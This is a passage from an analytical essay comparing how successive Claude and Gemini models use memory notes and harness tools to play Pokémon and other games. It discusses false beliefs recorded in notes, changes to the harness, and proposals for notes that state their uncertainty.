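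Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. In the deck-building card game Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, so the gain for Opus 4.8 could have been tiny. In the Pokémon Emerald experiments by Karten and colleagues, the full set of memory, programs and self-editing helped Gemini Pro but not the much weaker Flash-Lite.

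These comparisons fit the blogger's view that memory tools are only as good as the model using them. The tools are still useful, since the stronger models gained a lot from them. One of Karten's co-authors wrote online that their work shows long tasks are a harness problem rather than a problem of model scale. In the same summary, the co-author added that a model must already be useful to improve its own harness, conceding much of the blogger's point.

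A weaker model can do worse with notes than without them. In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a program explored Game Boy games by seeking out unfamiliar screens, and the open model Gemma 4 then turned the most interesting stretches of play into written guides. With the guides, task completion rose by 22 per cent in some games but fell by 30 per cent in the worst case.

Changing a model's notes while keeping the model fixed also affects its performance. In the island experiment, Cloos and colleagues examined one of the worst tower builders among their Claude Opus 4.7 agents. It knew how to make plenty of blocks, but its memory file contained the claim that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After they deleted every mention of this claim, the agent built significantly higher towers. The model was already capable of building higher towers,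 so at that point the note was limiting it.

The model had also written the note, but other agents running the same model recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none. The false beliefs an agent records seem to depend partly on chance. This makes it harder to compare Claude versions on Pokémon, because each version usually had a single long run.

### From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

Viewers who watched several generations of Claude agree that it got better at using its notes and noticing repetition. The table below summarises their impressions. The entries for Opus 4.6 are the least certain, because the main account of that run comes from someone who did not follow it closely.

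| Model | Using its notes | Noticing repetition | Giving up failed ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrote many, read them seldom and unpredictably | Rarely used anything older than a few messages | Lost on purpose at least eight times in a row |
| Opus 4.5 | Could usually repeat a route it had written down | Kept track of roughly the last 15 minutes | Quick in simple areas, but spent weeks in Silph Co. |
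| Opus 4.6 | Kept tidier files, but deleted a valuable description | Probably better than Opus 4.5 | Less stubborn than Opus 4.7, by one account |
| Opus 4.7 | Solved boulder puzzles again from its notes | Better than Opus 4.5 | Often changed tactics, sometimes too soon |

The memory files provide some direct evidence. According to Anthropic, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files after 14,000 steps and was still in the second town. It recorded what characters said, whether or not it mattered, and two of its files covered nearly the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same step count, Opus 4.6 had three badges, ten files sorted into directories, and a file of lessons from its own failures. One lesson was that entering a maze of sliding tiles from a different row leads to a different destination, so it should try every entrance.

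The step counts changed even more. Opus 4.5 needed about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, most of them in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion. Opus 4.6 got there in about 30,000. Much of the difference must have come from avoiding those two delays, but with only one run of each model, it is hard to know how much of that was better judgement rather than luck. Opus 4.5 eventually picked up the Card Key for no apparent reason and could just as easily have done so on the first day.

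Opus 4.7 then finished the game in May 2026. After narrowly losing to the champion, it bought healing items and came back better prepared, which earlier versions had seldom managed. According to the viewers' account of the run, it succeeded through a series of smaller improvements rather than a great leap in intelligence, and the decisive one was being able to see the switches in Victory Road. Better vision is an improvement in the model, as the blogger predicted, but the blogger had better judgement in mind.

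### What else had changed

The harness changed along with the model, and not every change helped Claude. By the time of Opus 4.7, Hershey had removed the critic, several visual hints, some general advice, and limits on files and button presses meant to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 therefore finished with less guidance than 3.7 Sonnet had received. Removing the critic may have helped, however, because it had sometimes reinforced Claude's errors.

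Other changes made the game easier. Before Opus 4.5's run, Hershey changed the harness to label arrow tiles as obstacles and to wait until the character stopped sliding before taking a screenshot. These changes made the Rocket Hideout, where earlier versions had stalled, somewhat simpler. Opus 4.7 also had stored screenshots and the zoom tool, which it used to read the arrows there.

Opus 4.7 could also enter longer sequences of buttons in one step. It could press A several times during a conversation or menu, so it needed fewer steps to run from a random battle. One viewer thought this mattered more than the zoom tool because battle screens took up less of the context. If so, Claude could keep more of a puzzle in context before the harness cleared its history. Another viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, even though it took fewer steps.

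Opus 4.7 obtained the item that teaches Dig when its team was full of Pokémon that could not learn it, and later threw the item away to make room. One viewer considered this lucky, because Dig had set earlier versions back so far. Another doubted that losing Dig decided the run. Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved them several times, so Dig would probably have wasted time without ending its chances.

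Nobody reran the older models on the new harness. The most useful comparison would start Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at the entrance to Victory Road and run each several times with the old harness and several times with the new one. If Opus 4.6 still failed with the new harness and Opus 4.7 succeeded with the old one, the improvement would be mostly due to the model. The test would leave out most of the game, but it would cover the place where two successive versions of Claude got stuck.

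### Gemini with less help

Gemini's later runs are a better test of the claim that a strong harness was essential. Zhang gradually removed parts of the harness, and around March 2026 Gemini completed Pokémon Blue without the automatic map, the ready-made helpers for paths and boulders, or the list of passable squares. Viewers considered the remaining harness comparable to Claude's, though Gemini could still write its own programs to find paths.

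This run weakens the argument from Gemini's first victory. The elaborate harness got an early model through the game, but a later Gemini run did not need most of it. Gemini may, however, have taken over some of Zhang's work. According to one of Karten's co-authors, people edited the harness at first, but by the time of Pokémon Crystal, Gemini was writing reusable tools and truth tables, which list what happens for each combination of switches in a puzzle. A truth table could have helped Claude Opus 4.5 in the Cinnabar Mansion.

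The race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* comes closer to isolating the model's effect, because both versions played in Zhang's harness. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges. It estimates that the newer model was at least twice as fast, and perhaps eight times as fast. The exact ratio is a guess because Gemini 2.5 Pro never finished. Gemini 3 Pro also lost more time to overloaded servers, so elapsed time understates its lead.

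Both models used much the same harness, so the result is good evidence that the model matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was better at dropping false beliefs, because it could also have remembered more about Crystal or read the screen better, and a single race can't separate these advantages. Gemini 3 Pro still sometimes persisted with a bad assumption, as when it spent hours pressing the wrong buttons on the in-game radio.

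### Claude Fable 5 without the usual aids

Anthropic says earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 completed it using only raw screenshots. The harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or additional information about the state of the game. Anthropic does not say in its announcement how many attempts or steps this took, or what mistakes Fable 5 made.

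Fable must still have had some form of memory, because a whole playthrough would not fit in its context. Qingze Hu made that assumption when building the harness for the independent replication. At each turn, Fable received one screenshot and its own notes. Every 20 turns, it wrote a summary that replaced the history. It had no location label, map or critic, so there were fewer outside checks on false beliefs than on any of the 2025 streams.

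Fable won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu, who read all of its reasoning, found that Fable took some detours and retested walls it should have remembered, but describes no false belief that delayed it for long. On Route 1, Fable bumped into a ledge while heading north, searched along it for a gap and wrote down that the player can cross ledges only downwards. That note remained correct and useful through dozens of summaries.

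Fable had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest by turn 679 but did not reach the next city until turn 1,381, a gap of over a third of the run. It caught a Pikachu in between and may have been training its team, but it could also have been lost. Someone should check whether a mistaken idea about the exit caused the delay, which should be possible because Hu published the full log.

The run also stopped on Route 3, before Mt. Moon and all the places where earlier versions of Claude spent days or weeks acting on a false belief. Anthropic's completed run shows that Fable can get past the equivalent places in FireRed, but only the logs of that run could show whether it avoided such beliefs or recovered from them.

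In the fan-made game described in *The Brave Wanderer*, Fable had the same harness as in FireRed and took notes about as often, updating them 66 times compared with 68 and writing 99 summaries compared with 100. Yet it made much less progress and met repeated dialogue 34 times instead of six. It repeatedly stepped onto the same kind of water prompt. Fable noticed the problem and wrote in its notes that a repeating conversation meant it should try another way.

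Neither side of the original argument fully explains this. Fable was a far better model than 3.7 Sonnet and used its memory sensibly, but it still got lost. It invented a shorthand for drawing maps in its notes, but Hu doubts that text can map a whole island well enough. If Hu is right, the memory system was partly at fault, because an automatic map would have stored details of the island that written notes could not.

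But more elaborate memory is not enough by itself. Ashok and colleagues built an agent with three levels of control, separate memories for text and images, and plans that it revised after reflection. In two little-documented fan-made Pokémon games, the agent failed to obtain even its first Pokémon. The models they quizzed answered nearly every question about Pokémon Red correctly, but fewer than 30 per cent of those about how to progress in the fan-made games. Fable got further in its own unfamiliar game with a page of notes, but the games differed, so the comparison is loose.

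### Notes that admit doubt

Hu also changed the instructions for how the model should treat its notes. In an early run, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and relied on this note for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu then added the rule "Your notes are your own past guesses, not ground truth." If the model had noted that the game was frozen, it was to look at the screen again and try something.

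This instruction is nearly the opposite of the one Claude had in 2025, which was to rely on its stored memories. It may be part of the reason Fable did not get stuck in the same way, but Hu never ran Fable without it. Because the small model and Fable also had different instructions, the difference in their results can't be attributed to the model alone.

Fable sometimes expressed doubt in its notes. Its comment on the unexplored staircase in the fan-made game was "(to town/PokeCenter?)", whereas 3.7 Sonnet's notes at Mt. Moon had no such question mark. But Fable wrote the comment only 32 turns before the run ended, and Hu does not report that it climbed the stairs.

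Fable's earlier doubt about the "PokeCenter-like" building did not lead it to check. Going inside would have taken a few button presses, but Fable had no immediate use for the answer. In FireRed, it wrote down its rival's choice of Charmander without hedging but still waited for the screen to confirm it. Marking a guess as a guess lets the model check it later, but it still needs a reason to do so.

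One of Opus 4.6's notes, quoted by Anthropic, is more useful than a question mark: "B1F y=16 wall CONFIRMED SOLID at ALL x=9-28 (step 14557)". It shows which 20 squares it covers and when Claude wrote it, so a later reader can see that the squares on either side remain untested. But the reader can't tell whether Claude walked into all 20 squares or judged them from the picture. The word "confirmed" helps little, since 3.7 Sonnet had also called its imaginary route to Cerulean City confirmed.

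A harness could instead require a probability for each conclusion. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes storing several possible conclusions with their probabilities, so that the agent can revise them as evidence arrives. For instance, if a call to an online service fails, the agent might record a temporary limit on requests as one possible cause and try again later. The paper reports promising gains on long conversations and simulated household tasks.

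A made-up example shows what this could have done at Mt. Moon. Suppose Claude had recorded odds of 4 to 1 that it was past the cave. Suppose also that a search for Cerulean City would fail a quarter of the time if Claude was right and every time if it was wrong. Each failed search would divide the odds by four:

| Failed searches | Odds that Claude is past the cave | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
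| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Even if Claude had started with odds of 999 to 1 that it had cleared Mt. Moon, five failed searches would have brought them just below even. It searched and blacked out at least eight times. But if Claude treated "cleared Mt. Moon" as certain, no number of failed searches could have lowered the odds. The example assumes that each search covers new ground and that Claude recognises it as a failure. Claude often searched the same walls and celebrated its blackouts, so it might also have misjudged how much each search counted against its belief.

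Corrections may also be partial or temporary. *KEEPER* describes an agent that was in the kitchen, but whose memory placed it in the bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in a pot that was empty. One update corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot, even though the agent had repeatedly observed that it was empty. The memory later got the room wrong again. The same observation contained the evidence for both corrections, so better access to evidence would not have been enough to fix the memory.

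Researchers still lack good measurements of how often models write false notes. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found that invented memories were rare in normal use but more common when a model made hundreds of updates in a row. Gemini's second run, with roughly 370 summaries, may have been long enough to face this higher risk. The paper also found that hints about how to organise memory made far more difference than the choice between two memory systems. Newer models followed these hints better but often still organised their memory badly without them.

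Nobody seems to have published a rate for Pokémon. Hu's FireRed logs would be a good place to start, because they contain 68 updates to the notes and every picture Fable saw. Someone could check each statement against the game, record whether Fable had marked it as uncertain, and count the turns until it corrected or deleted the false ones. Repeating this for an older Claude model, with the same harness and instructions, would show whether newer models write fewer false notes or just drop them sooner.
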